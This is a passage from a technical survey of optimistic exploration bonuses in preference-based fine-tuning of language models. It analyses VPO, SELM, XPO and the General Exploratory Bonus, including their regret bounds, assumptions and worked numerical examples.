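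With too few comparisons, the likelihood cannot keep the rare response's estimated lead finite. Once the lead is large, each further unit adds about 0.9 to J\* and, for each comparison the rare response has lost, about 1 to the negative log-likelihood. If it has lost fewer than 0.9α comparisons, the criterion keeps improving as the lead grows. The theory prevents an infinite lead by limiting the size of the reward parameters. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps.

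The bias is strongest when finding a better response would gain the most. The first section described a response that the reference model produces once in ten thousand samples. With β = 0.05, the belief that this response is better than the others by 1 has a centred J\* of 0.54, and the belief that it is worse by 1 has a centred J\* of about 0.0001. With β = 1, both values are below 0.0001, so the bias hardly distinguishes the two beliefs, but finding the response would gain little anyway.

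All this assumes that the learner finds the overall minimum of the criterion, and gradient training may not. In the two-response example, J\* is zero when the rewards are equal and rises in both directions, though faster when the rare response is ahead. The bias therefore has no slope at the reference model, so a policy that starts there moves first in whichever direction the data push it. If the rare response loses its first comparison, its estimated reward falls below the common response's, and the bias then lowers it further. The overall minimum can still be where the rare response is ahead, but a learner that takes small downhill steps will not reach it.

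The choice of π_cal matters as much as the size of α. If π_cal produced the two responses equally often, instead of 90% and 10% of the time, J\* would be −0.506 for the belief that the rare response is better and 0.910 for the belief that it is worse, so the bias would discourage the rare response. In this example, the reversal happens once π_cal produces the rare response more than about 15% of the time. The bias steers the policy away from whatever π_cal produces, so it encourages exploration only if π_cal resembles what the learner already does.

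Cen and colleagues leave better rules for choosing α and π_cal to future work. In their online runs with language models, they used the policy's own losing responses as π_cal. These responses change during training, whereas the theory requires a fixed distribution. The DPO loss already lowers the probability of losing responses, which makes it harder to attribute any improvement in those runs to optimism.

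### Self-Exploring Language Models

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, arrived at nearly the same loss independently. Their method, SELM, begins with a simpler form of optimism, in which the learner looks for a reward function that fits the comparisons and also gives some response a very high reward. They then make two changes. They add the usual KL penalty, and they subtract the average reward of the reference model's responses. The learner maximises

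−L(r) + α · max over π of { E_π[r(x, y)] − E_ref[r(x, y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

where L is the average negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, y comes from π and y′ comes from the reference model. The problem is bilevel because finding the best policy for each reward function is an optimisation inside the search for the best reward function. Since E_ref[r] does not depend on π, the bonus equals J\*(r) − E_ref[r].

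Adding a constant to every reward raises both parts of this difference equally, so the constant cancels. The subtraction has the same effect as centring, and for any reward function it gives the same bonus as VPO does when π_cal is the reference model. In the example, rewards of 0 and 2 give 0.494 − 0.2 = 0.294, while rewards of 2 and 0 give 1.910 − 1.8 = 0.110.

To obtain a loss for the policy, Zhang and colleagues set the reward equal to β log(π/π_ref), often called the implicit reward. For this reward Z(x) is 1 and J\* is zero, so the entire bonus comes from the subtracted average:

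−E_ref[r] = −β · E_ref[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

In VPO, the average reward is zero and J\* serves as the bonus. The two derivations give the same quantity, but the training procedures differ in several ways.

| | VPO (Cen and colleagues) | SELM (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the comparisons | DPO loss, summed over comparisons | DPO loss, averaged over comparisons |
| Removing the constant | Centre the reward under π_cal | Subtract the average reward under π_ref |
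| Source of the bonus | J\*(r) | The subtracted average |
| Extra term in the loss | αβ · E_cal[log π] | αβ · E_ref[log π] |
| Reference model | Stays fixed | Becomes the latest policy after each iteration |
| New responses per prompt | Two, from the current policy | One, ranked against two from an existing dataset |

The effect of α depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average over comparisons. A sum grows as comparisons accumulate, so the relative weight of a constant α shrinks, as Kumar and Becker's conditions require. With an average, a constant α keeps its relative weight however large the dataset becomes. Zhang and colleagues say that the DPO loss eventually dominates as feedback accumulates, but this follows only if the loss is a sum. In their experiments, they divide a preference dataset into three equal parts and train on one part per iteration, so the data do not accumulate.

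In each iteration, the current model writes one new response to each prompt. A ranking model compares it with the preferred and rejected responses already in the dataset, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. The extra term lowers the probability of the new response, with β absorbed into α. The trained model then becomes the reference model, so each iteration lowers the probability of the latest model's responses instead of the original model's.

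Zhang and colleagues also argue that the extra term makes exploration more selective. They say that DPO favours unseen responses indiscriminately, because it lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's responses, whereas their term lowers the probability of responses with a low implicit reward in particular. In support, they prove that the term lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimises implicit reward subject to a KL penalty. However, their proof shows that this policy is always the reference model. The theorem therefore restates that the extra term further lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, and gives no reason to expect better choices among the unseen ones. They also find that SELM's responses have higher implicit rewards than DPO's, but this does not establish that exploration is more selective. If each model scores its own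 responses, the average implicit reward is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not how good its responses are.

### The regret bound for VPO

Online VPO follows the usual online loop, with both responses from the current policy and L_VPO as the loss. Cen and colleagues bound its regret when the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They assume that the list of features has length at most 1, that the list of true weights has length at most C, and that the estimated weights stay within the same limit. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

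Regret(T) ≤ exp(2C + C/β) · √(κ · d · T)

κ is the largest ratio of π_cal(y|x) to π_ref(y|x) over all responses, and it equals 1 if the two distributions are the same. For large T, the theorem sets α to about exp(−(2C + C/β)) · √(T/(κ · d · log T)), so the learner needs to know C and the number of rounds in advance. If the learner collects M comparisons per round instead of one, the bound falls by a factor of √M.

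The √T growth matches that of upper-confidence-bound methods in contextual bandits with numerical rewards. The proof splits the regret into an understatement and an overstatement, as *Maximize to Explore* does. The exponential factor enters for two reasons, both in the bound on the overstatement.

The factor exp(2C) appears because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward differences, and two rewards can differ by as much as 2C. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of its comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%. An estimate can therefore predict verdicts almost perfectly and still have a large error in the reward.

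The factor exp(C/β) comes from sampling both responses from the current policy. Centring defines rewards relative to the average response from π_cal, but the data compare the policy's responses only with each other. The proof therefore relies on the policy occasionally producing the responses that π_cal produces. Such a response may be up to exp(2C/β) times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, and taking a square root later in the proof reduces this factor to exp(C/β). If one response in each pair came from π_cal, this step would be unnecessary. Xie and colleagues draw one response from the reference model and avoid the exponential dependence on 1/β.

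The VPO regret bound grows exponentially with 1/β, so it is uninformative when β is small. With C = 1, κ = 1 and ten features, the bound on the average loss per round falls below 1 after about 4,000 comparisons if β = 1, but only after about 265 billion if β = 0.1. The lower bound that Xie and colleagues prove for online DPO, a passive method, also grows exponentially with 1/β. The VPO theorem therefore does not show that VPO does better than passive exploration when β is small, which is where deliberate exploration should help most. VPO may still do much better in practice, since an upper bound can be far above the true regret.

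In the second version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues added a regret bound for a variant of SELM that compares the policy's response with one from the reference model. The proof uses a technique from Xie and colleagues. The bound also grows with √T, but it contains a factor exp(R), where R is the largest absolute value of log(π/π_ref) for any policy in the class. A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model, so R has to grow roughly like 1/β and the exponential dependence returns.

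### Tests on synthetic bandits

Cen and colleagues compared VPO with an unbiased maximum-likelihood fit on two artificial problems, with π_cal equal to the reference model in both. The first had one prompt and ten responses, with true rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1 and β = 1. In the second, each prompt was two random numbers, there were fifty responses, and rewards were linear in ten features, with β = 5. Each iteration added five comparisons and then took 20 optimisation steps, which solved the fit only approximately. The results are averages over 50 runs of 1,000 iterations.

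On both problems, VPO with a suitable α had lower total regret in the long run than the unbiased fit. Its regret was slightly higher in the first 100 iterations, as expected when a method tries uncertain responses early. Cen and colleagues plot results for α = 0.1 and α = 1. For the ten-response problem with C = 1, the theorem's formula gives an α of about 0.4 if we ignore the unspecified constant, which is roughly the same scale as the values in the experiment.

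However, neither problem needs much exploration. In the ten-response problem, Cen and colleagues generate the reference model in a way that gives every response a probability of at least 3.9%. Each iteration's five comparisons show ten responses, so an unbiased learner at the reference model would see even the rarest response about once every three iterations. The possible gain is also small, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, a learner that never moved from the reference model would lose only about 0.04 per round. The experiment shows that the bias can improve on an unbiased fit when every response is easy to find, but it does not test whether the bias helps find a good response that the reference model almost never produces.

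## How does the bonus work token by token?

VPO and SELM treat a whole response as one action. In the same week of May 2024, Xie and colleagues published Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which uses nearly the same bonus, but they derived it for a model that chooses one token at a time. Their bound on the number of comparisons does not include VPO's factor exp(C/β).

In the token-level problem, the state s_h is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a_h is the next token. Adding that token gives exactly one next state, so only the prompt is random. Any token may receive a reward, but the rater's verdict depends only on the total, r(x, y).

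### The algorithm

The learner fixes the number of rounds T, the penalty β and the bias strength α. It starts with π₁ = π_ref and an empty dataset. Round t has four steps:

1. The learner draws a prompt x_t, samples a response y_t from its current policy π_t, and samples another response ỹ_t from the reference model.
2. A rater picks the better of the two.
3. The learner adds the pair and the verdict to its dataset.
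4. From its class of policies Π, the learner takes as π_{t+1} the policy that minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ_i|x_i) + L_DPO(π), with the sum over i = 1, …, t

At the end it returns whichever of its policies has the highest regularised value, which Xie and colleagues suggest finding with validation data.

With α = 0, this is online DPO except that one response in each pair comes from the reference model. The sum is the only new term, and it takes one line of code and no extra sampling because the learner already has the responses ỹ_i. Cen and colleagues interpret XPO as VPO with the reference model as π_cal.

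The two methods scale the bonus differently. XPO's α multiplies one log-probability per round, so after t rounds it has about the same effect as a VPO bias strength of αt/β. The XPO theorem sets α proportional to β/√T, so the equivalent VPO strength grows steadily during the run and ends at around √T, the same order as in the VPO theorem.

### Values for unfinished text

Let V\*(s) be the highest regularised value that any policy can still earn from the partial text s. Let Q\*(s, a) be the value of adding token a to s and continuing optimally. Working backwards from the end of the response, where V\* is zero,

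Q\*(s_h, a_h) = r(s_h, a_h) + V\*(s_{h+1})

V\*(s_h) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s_h) · exp(Q\*(s_h, a)/β), with the sum over tokens a

and the optimal policy is π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/β).

Here is an invented example with β = 1. The reference model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. A ends the response, while B is followed by C or D with equal probability. The response BC has reward 2, and the responses A and BD have reward 0. The value after B is log(0.5 · e² + 0.5), or 1.434. The value of the prompt is log(0.9 + 0.1 · e^1.434), or 0.277. The optimal policy starts with B 32% of the time, although B has no reward by itself, and then continues with C 88% of the time.

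Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and adding up over the tokens of a response gives

β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ [Q\*(s_h, a_h) − V\*(s_h)] = Σ [r(s_h, a_h) + V\*(s_{h+1}) − V\*(s_h)] = r(x, y) − V\*(x)

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the prompt remains. For BC, the two tokens contribute 1.157 and 0.566, which add up to 1.723, or 2 − 0.277.

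For whole responses, this is the formula behind DPO, with V\*(x) in place of β log Z(x). In the token-level derivation, each token's log-ratio measures how much the value of choosing that token exceeds the value of the text before it. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that token-level rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one for text, because subtracting V\*(s_{h+1}) from Q\*(s_h, a_h) recovers the reward.

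Xie and colleagues extend the formula to policies that are not optimal. Suppose a policy has the same form as π\*, but with some guess f in place of Q\*, and let V_f be the value computed from f. Then

β log(π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V_f(x) + Σ [f(s_h, a_h) − r(s_h, a_h) − V_f(s_{h+1})]

Each term of the sum is a Bellman error, the gap between the value that f assigns to a token and the reward plus value that follow. In the DPO loss, V_f(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The policy then correctly predicts the odds of each verdict only if the Bellman errors have the same total for both responses. DPO therefore fits a value function without computing one, which Xie and colleagues call implicit Q\*-approximation.

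### Why less probability for reference responses means more optimism

As in the derivation of VPO, the learner can average the formula for the optimal policy, here over the reference model's responses:

V\*(x) = E_ref[r(x, y)] − β · E_ref[log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

If we put any other policy π into the right-hand side, we get a value we can call π's implied value. The learner does not know the average reward of the reference responses, but that average is the same for every candidate policy. If two candidates fit the comparisons equally well, the one that gives reference responses a lower log-probability has the higher implied value. XPO favours that candidate by adding α times those log-probabilities to the loss.

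In the example, the reference model's implied value is its average reward, 0.1, and the optimal policy's is 0.277. The difference of 0.177 is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π\*), of which 0.134 comes from the choice between A and B and 0.043 from the choice between C and D. The later choice contributes less because the average is over texts that the reference model writes, and only 10% of those begin with B. The bonus therefore acts mainly on choices that the reference model often faces, and has little direct effect deep inside texts that it rarely begins.

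### Splitting the regret

The proof starts from an exact formula for the regret of any policy π. Let ν be any other policy, and let r be the true reward. Then

J\*(r) − J(r, π) = β · E_ν[log π − log π\*] + { E_π[β log(π/π_ref) − r] − E_ν[β log(π/π_ref) − r] }

J(r, π) is defined as −E_π[β log(π/π_ref) − r]. For the optimal policy, the bracketed expression equals −V\*(x) for every response, so it has the same average over responses from ν as over responses from π\*. (The published proof drops the minus sign before V\*, but this doesn't affect the result.) Subtracting one value of J from the other, then adding and subtracting β · E_ν[log π], gives the formula.

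In XPO, ν is the reference model. The part outside the braces is then how far the policy's implied value falls below the true optimum, and optimism makes this gap small or negative. The part in braces is prediction error, or how much the policy overrates its own responses relative to the reference model's.

Two policies in the example show why it matters whether regret comes from shortfall or prediction error. A policy that stays at the reference model has a regret of 0.177, all of it shortfall. Its prediction error is zero because its responses have the same distribution as the reference model's. The policy that would be optimal if BD had the reward of 2 instead of BC has exactly the right implied value, and its regret of 0.484 is all prediction error. This policy writes BD 28% of the time, so raters will soon show that BD is no better than A. The bonus leads the learner to risk prediction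 errors like this one, which its own data can correct.

As in the proof for *Maximize to Explore*, the chosen policy scores at least as well as the true optimal one, so it cannot have a large shortfall or fit past comparisons badly, except by chance. The proof must still show that a policy with small errors on past responses also has small errors on the responses it generates next.

### Coverability

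Coverability supplies this step. Choose one distribution μ over responses and find the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all policies in Π and all responses. The coverability coefficient C_cov is the smallest value of this ratio that any choice of μ can achieve. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an equivalent way to compute it is to take the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each outcome and add these up. For a single prompt,

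C_cov = Σ max π(y|x), with the maximum over policies in Π and the sum over responses y

C_cov is 1 if all the policies are identical. If no two of them ever produce the same response, it equals the number of policies.

In the earlier example, the reference model produces the good response once in ten thousand samples, and β = 0.05. If Π contains only the reference model and the optimal policy, C_cov is about 2. But the optimal policy produces the good response about 10,000 times as often as the reference model does. Guarantees for passive methods depend on ratios like this one, which compare each policy with the reference model instead of with the best possible μ.

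In the proof, a response counts as new until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y|x). However long the run, the learner produces at most 2 · C_cov new responses on average. Past policies gave all other responses enough probability that the existing comparisons limit the error on them.

Leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards, the average regret is then at most about

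(α/β) · C_cov + (β/α) · log|Π| / T

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. As in the earlier proofs, the best α balances the two terms, which makes α/β equal to √(log|Π|/(C_cov · T)). Only the ratio α/β appears in the bound, so β drops out once the learner has chosen α.

### The theorem and its assumptions

With that choice of α, suitably reduced for the range of rewards, Xie and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the returned policy π̂ satisfies, up to a constant,

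J\*(r) − J(r, π̂) ≤ (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T)

Total rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and V_max is defined below. For a fixed range of rewards, getting within ε of the best policy takes about C_cov · log|Π|/ε² comparisons. The theorem also assumes the Bradley-Terry model and three conditions on Π, each of which is hard to satisfy with a real language model.

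**Realisability** requires the policy class Π to contain the optimal policy. For a language model, Π is the set of policies that one network can represent with different weights. The network writes from left to right, so some setting of the weights must give the right probability to even the first token, which depends on the value of everything that could follow. As β shrinks, V\* approaches the best reward still within reach. On a hard mathematical problem, the network would then have to represent which openings lead to a proof before it had written any of the proof. Xie and colleagues call realisability a minimal assumption, which is fair for a theoretical analysis because a learner cannot return a policy that its network cannot represent.

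The number of comparisons needed also depends on the size of the policy class. For a network with eight billion 16-bit weights, log|Π| is about 90 billion, so the theorem, read literally, requires at least that many comparisons. Xie and colleagues use finite classes for simplicity and say that standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. Even so, the theorem is better evidence about how the number of comparisons grows than about how many a real model needs.

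The bounded density ratio condition requires |log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))| to be at most V_max/β for every policy in Π and every response. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so with β = 0.1 and V_max = 1, a 500-token response reaches the limit of 10 if each token's probability rises by about 2%. A real model would need a larger V_max, but the bound grows only linearly with V_max.

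Without such a limit, the XPO loss, like VPO's, may have no minimum. In their preprint's experiments, Xie and colleagues limited the log-ratio in the bonus to between −500 and 500, which corresponds to a V_max of 50 with their β of 0.1.

**Coverability.** The theorem is informative only if C_cov is small. If Π contained every possible policy, C_cov would be the number of possible responses, which is 10^2500 for 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A real network is more restricted, because a change in its weights that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of similar responses. Xie and colleagues give no estimate of C_cov for an actual model. The definition compares exact texts, so two policies that always make the same argument in different words do not overlap. A more general version of the theorem replaces C_cov with a measure of how much errors on past responses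 limit errors on new ones. When rewards are linear in d known features, that measure is about d.

### How the bound depends on β

In the linear case with ten features and rewards between −1 and 1, as in the earlier VPO calculation, the XPO bound on the average loss per round falls below 1 after about 1.2 million comparisons for both β = 1 and β = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The VPO bound does so after about 4,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 265 billion at β = 0.1. VPO has the better guarantee when β is above roughly 0.26, and XPO has the better one below that. Online DPO can need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β even when C_cov is at most 2.

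Because the bound has no exponential in 1/β, Xie and colleagues can also let β shrink as T grows and obtain a guarantee for the reward itself, without the KL penalty. But β can still affect the bound through C_cov. Suppose that the reference model produces each of 1,000 unusual responses once in 10,000 samples. Suppose also that Π contains the reference model and, for each unusual response, the policy that would be optimal if that response alone had a reward of 1. With β = 1, these policies barely differ from the reference model, and C_cov is about 1.2. With β = 0.05, each of them writes its favoured response almost every time, and C_cov is about 1,001. The learner then has to test the thousand possibilities separately, because in this class feedback on one unusual response gives no information about the others. XPO doesn't have to wait for a rare response to turn up by chance, but it still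 has to test many unrelated candidates.

The factor exp(2R_max) also remains, for the same reason as VPO's exp(2C). In the linear case, raising R_max from 2 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about a million.

### Where the argument can fail

As with VPO, the theorem assumes that the learner exactly minimises its loss in every round, which gradient training may not do. The bonus makes the loss non-convex even for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters up to a normalising term.

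The example with A, BC and BD shows how the difficulty depends on β. With β = 1, the implied value exceeds the reference model's average reward by 0.177 if the policy treats either BC or BD as worth 2 and the other as worth 0. Halfway between these two cases, with each worth 1, the excess is 0.059. With β = 0.1, the excess is 1.60 in either case and 0.67 halfway between. A learner that has moved toward the wrong response must pass through this lower excess to reach the other one, and the drop gets larger as β shrinks.

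Xie and colleagues expect the loss to become harder to minimise as β approaches zero, where it becomes an older form of optimism that is computationally intractable in general. When β is roughly R_max or larger, the loss is convex, but the policy stays close to the reference model and exploration is of little use. The theorem therefore leaves open whether any practical training procedure can find the policies it describes when β is small.

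The value formula also requires deterministic transitions. Suppose that in the example a coin toss, instead of the model, decided whether C or D followed B. The model would have made the same choice in both cases, so β log(π/π_ref) would be the same for BC and BD even though their rewards differ by 2. No policy could then satisfy the formula for every response, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss is unsuitable for such problems without further changes. The theorem does cover ordinary text generation and the use of a calculator that always returns the same answer to the same input, because transitions can be unknown as long as they are deterministic. It does not cover a conversation in which the user's next message can vary.

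## Does KL regularisation cancel the exploratory bonus?

VPO, SELM and XPO all add a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of certain responses, usually those of the reference model. Their derivations present this term as a form of optimism. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Li, Oh and Li argue that this justification fails, and they propose a replacement. In their account, the KL penalty inside J\*(r) cancels the bonus, and several other penalties turn it into a pull back toward the reference model.

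### How the bonus disappears

The argument starts from a learner that minimises ℓ(r, D) − α · J\*(r), which Li and colleagues take to be the method of both VPO and SELM. They write the optimal value in its closed form:

J\*(r) = β · E[log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)]]

The inner average is Z(x). They then use the result behind DPO, that every reward function predicts the same verdicts as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. The learner can therefore search over policies instead of reward functions. With this reward, exp(r/β) is just π/π_ref, so

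J\*(r) = β · E[log E_ref[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]] = β · E[log Σ π(y|x)] = β · log 1 = 0

The bonus is zero for every policy, so only the DPO loss remains. Li and colleagues conclude that a learner arrives at the same policies with or without the bonus.

The algebra is correct, and Zhang and colleagues use the same substitution to derive SELM's loss.

### The constant decides the result

The weak step is replacing r with β log(π/π_ref). This shifts all the rewards on a prompt by the same constant, which changes J\* but not ℓ. For each set of preferences, the replacement picks the one reward function whose optimal value is zero on every prompt. The bonus vanishes because of that choice, and centring picks a different reward function.

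The earlier two-response example with β = 1 shows the difference. The reference model produces the rare response 10% of the time, and the policy that would be optimal if the rare response were better by 2 produces it 45% of the time. For this policy, the replacement gives a reward of −0.494 to the common response and 1.506 to the rare one, so J\* is log(0.549 + 0.451), or 0. With centring on the reference model, J\* for the same policy was 0.294.

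The opposite belief, that the rare response is worse by 2, also gets 0 under the replacement, so the bias no longer favours either belief.

Without a convention for the constant, the biased fit has no minimum. The lemma states no such convention, so the biased solution it compares with the ordinary DPO solution does not exist.

However, a version of the claim would hold if the learner could add any constant up to 10 to every reward. It would add 10 whatever policy it chose, so the bias would not affect the policy. Reward biasing therefore works on comparisons only if something, such as centring, ties the constant to the preferences.

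Li and colleagues also explain the failure intuitively. The KL penalty keeps the optimal policy near the reference model, so the easiest way to raise J\* is to raise the rewards of responses that the reference model already produces often. This is accurate for J\* without centring, because raising the reward of one response by a small amount raises J\* by that amount times π_r(y|x), the probability that the optimal policy gives the response. When the policy still equals the reference model, this probability is 0.9 for the common response and 0.1 for the rare one.

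Centring on the reference model subtracts π_ref(y|x) from the factor. For the policy that produces the rare response 45% of the time, the factor becomes +0.351 for the rare response and −0.351 for the common one. The bias then pushes the rare response's reward higher. At the reference model both factors are zero, so the bias has no slope there.

### Other penalties

Li and colleagues extend the charge to the alpha-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between two distributions. Each member has a number a between 0 and 1 (the paper's own letter for it is α, but it has nothing to do with the bias strength). With u for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the penalty is β times

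E_ref[f(u)], where f(u) = [u^a − a·u − (1 − a)] / [a(a − 1)]

At a = 1, taken as a limit, this is the usual penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), which the paper calls reverse KL. At a = 0 it is the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and a = ½ gives a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance. (The paper's definition of f has the opposite sign from its proof. The sign above is the proof's, and it makes the penalty non-negative.)

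For any of these penalties, the reward for which π is optimal is β · f′(u) plus a constant for each prompt. If the learner drops the constant, as Li and colleagues do, the bonus becomes

β · E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)] = (β/a) · (E_ref[u^a] − 1)

The average of u under the reference model is always 1, because π sums to 1. When a is below 1, u^a is concave, so its average is at most 1 and reaches 1 only if π equals π_ref. A learner that maximised this bonus would therefore return to the reference model.

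The paper's last theorem extends this result to a wider class of divergences, but it does not hold for all of them. The proof finds a point where the slope is zero and assumes it is a maximum. For the Pearson chi-squared divergence, which the theorem covers, the bonus is β · (E_ref[u²] − 1), and the reference model minimises it. In the example, the policy that produces the rare response 45% of the time gets a bonus of 1.37 and the reference model gets 0, even with the constant dropped.

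Centring also reverses the result for the alpha-divergences. The table gives the bonus for the same policy with β = 1, using the rewards that make that policy optimal under each penalty. The reference model would have a bonus of 0 under every penalty.

| Penalty | Constant dropped | Rewards centred on π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (a = 1) | 0 | 0.294 |
| Hellinger (a = ½) | −0.169 | 0.229 |
| Forward KL (a = 0) | −0.294 | 0.203 |

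The last column can never be negative, by a short argument that is not taken from any of the papers in this dispute. If the reward averages zero under the reference model, then J(r, π_ref) = 0, because the penalty for distance from the reference model is also zero there. The best policy does at least as well, so J\*(r) ≥ 0, with equality only when π_ref is optimal for r. This holds for every penalty that is zero at the reference model. With centred rewards, the bonus is therefore lowest at the reference model, whereas in Li and colleagues' analysis it is highest there.

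Centring is harder to use with the other penalties. Under the usual KL penalty, computing the centred bonus requires only an average log-probability. Under forward KL, it requires the average of π_ref/π over whole responses, which a few samples can dominate. For example, if a policy makes each token of a 500-token response 2% less likely than the reference policy does, the ratio for that response is above 20,000.

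### The losses that learners train on

Li and colleagues accept that the losses used to train VPO, SELM and XPO are effective in practice, and they classify all three methods as special cases of their own framework. But they argue that these losses work only because of "adaptations and approximations" that do not follow from J\* and do not extend beyond KL.

They regard the average reward subtracted in SELM as such an adaptation. But Zhang and colleagues include the subtraction in their objective before deriving anything from it, so the lemma is about an objective that SELM does not use.

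The lemma does not apply to XPO either, because the unknown constant in a policy's implied value is the same for every policy. Li and colleagues object only that XPO's derivation depends on the logarithm in the KL penalty.

Their objection to VPO is partly right. They say the method assumes an ideal distribution π_cal under which the reward averages zero, cannot obtain it, and uses rejected responses instead. This reverses the order, because Cen and colleagues choose π_cal first and then shift each reward function so that it averages zero under π_cal. Using rejected responses still departs from the theory, but only because those responses change during training.

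Li and colleagues also compute their bonus on rejected responses only, so that it does not lower the probability of preferred ones. They argue that their guarantee still holds because rejected responses lie in regions of low probability. But both responses in a pair come from the same model, so losing a comparison does not show that a response was improbable. The bonus also lowers the probability of the responses it is computed on, so if rejected responses were rare, it would make them rarer. Restricting the bonus to rejected responses raised the win rate in all nine of their comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points, but the theorem does not explain why.

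### The General Exploratory Bonus

The proposed replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), starts from a new definition of optimism. Let π_s be the combination of all the policies that have produced data so far. A bonus B is optimistic if

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂B/∂π(y|x)] < 0

The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes the probability of response y up, or down if the derivative is negative. The condition requires this derivative to be lower for responses that past policies were more likely to produce. The learner cannot compute π_s, so Li and colleagues use π_ref instead.

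The extra term of SELM and XPO corresponds to the bonus −E_ref[log π]. Its derivative with respect to π is −π_ref/π, and differentiating that with respect to π_ref gives −1/π, so the condition holds. For VPO the bonus is −E_cal[log π], which does not contain π_ref, so the mixed derivative is zero unless π_cal changes with π_ref. VPO therefore meets the strict condition when π_cal is the reference model, but not for every π_cal. Li and colleagues leave out this restriction.

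GEB keeps the form of J\* but replaces the reward r inside it with another quantity, R, which may also depend on π_ref. They define u as the value for which β · f′(u) = R. After they drop a normalising term, the bonus is

B = (β/a) · (E_ref[u^a] − 1)

This is the earlier formula, except that the designer can choose u instead of having to use π/π_ref. If u depends only on π(y|x), any u that decreases as π increases and stays above a meets the condition. Li and colleagues offer three such choices. Each entry below is the quantity to average over the reference model's responses, with constants left out.

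| Penalty | u = 1 + a − π | u = 1/π | u = arctanh(1 − π) + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −π | 1/π | arctanh(1 − π) |
| Forward KL | log(1 − π) | −log π | log arctanh(1 − π) |
| Hellinger | √(1.5 − π) | 1/√π | √(arctanh(1 − π) + 0.5) |

Here arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and arctanh(1 − π) grows without limit as π approaches zero. The middle entry, −log π, is the bonus that SELM and XPO already use.

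This freedom means the bonus is no longer tied to the achievable reward. With u = 1/π under reverse KL, R equals −β log π(y|x), so R is highest for responses the policy is least likely to produce. J\*(R) then does not estimate how much reward any policy could get from the raters. The regret proofs for VPO and XPO depend on such an estimate. Li and colleagues prove that GEB satisfies the optimism condition, but they give no bound on regret or on the number of comparisons.

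### Problems with the optimism condition

The condition asks how the push changes when π_ref changes and π stays fixed. At the start of training, however, the policy is the reference model, so a response that is rare under one is equally rare under the other. This makes a large difference to the pushes in the two-response example:

- With the bonus −π, the push is −0.9 on the common response and −0.1 on the rare one, so probability moves to the rare response.
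- With −log π, the push is −1 on both. Probabilities must add up to one, so nothing moves.
- With 1/π, the push is −1.1 on the common response and −10 on the rare one, so probability moves away from the rare response.

All three bonuses meet the condition, but the third rises by 5.7 if the policy cuts the rare response's probability from 10% to 1.5% and falls by 0.14 if the policy raises it to 45%. The Hellinger version, 1/√π, also pushes the rare response down harder at first. The −π bonus, by contrast, improves on the logarithm in this example because it moves the policy toward the rare response from the start, whereas the logarithm does so only after the data have moved the policy off the reference model.

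These figures use the exact average over the reference model's responses. A learner estimates that average from samples, and its updates do not act directly on a response that never appears in them, so that response's probability can rise until it is first sampled. This may be why all three GEB variants, including 1/π, found a rarely sampled best arm in a simulated bandit with 1,000 arms. If so, their success came from a sampling effect that the optimism condition does not describe.

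The condition can also reject a bonus that encourages exploration. Under forward KL, the centred J\* fails the condition for any response that is now more than twice as likely as under the reference model, even though the bonus still pushes that response's probability up.

Another difficulty is that π is very small for a whole response. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^−60, so the bonus −π is negligible and the bonus 1/π is about 10^60. Li and colleagues used bias strengths between 50 and 10^−8, none of which could make either bonus comparable to the DPO loss. Their training runs presumably used a rescaled probability, such as an average per token, which the theorem does not cover.

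#### Is a rare response an untested one?

Using π_ref in place of π_s treats a low reference probability as a sign that the response hasn't been tried. This is reasonable at the start, when every response has come from the reference model, but becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In the first section's example with β = 0.05, a successful learner ends up producing the once-in-ten-thousand response almost every time. After raters have judged it in thousands of comparisons, its reference probability is still 0.0001, so it still counts as unexplored. An upper-confidence-bound bonus would have shrunk with each of those comparisons.

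The GEB algorithm has an optional step that makes the latest policy the new reference model after each iteration, as SELM does. This creates the opposite mistake, because a response that raters rejected many times in the first iteration looks untested again once the latest policy rarely produces it. Averaging the bonus over all the responses stored so far would avoid both mistakes. Those responses are samples from the past policies, and a bonus such as −log π can be estimated from samples of π_s without its probabilities.

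Low reference probability also covers gibberish, because a good reference model gives it a tiny probability. The condition does not distinguish gibberish from an unusual but excellent answer, and it requires the bonus to favour whichever is less probable under the reference model. Only the DPO loss, the distance penalty and whatever the network has learned about which texts resemble each other can keep gibberish out.

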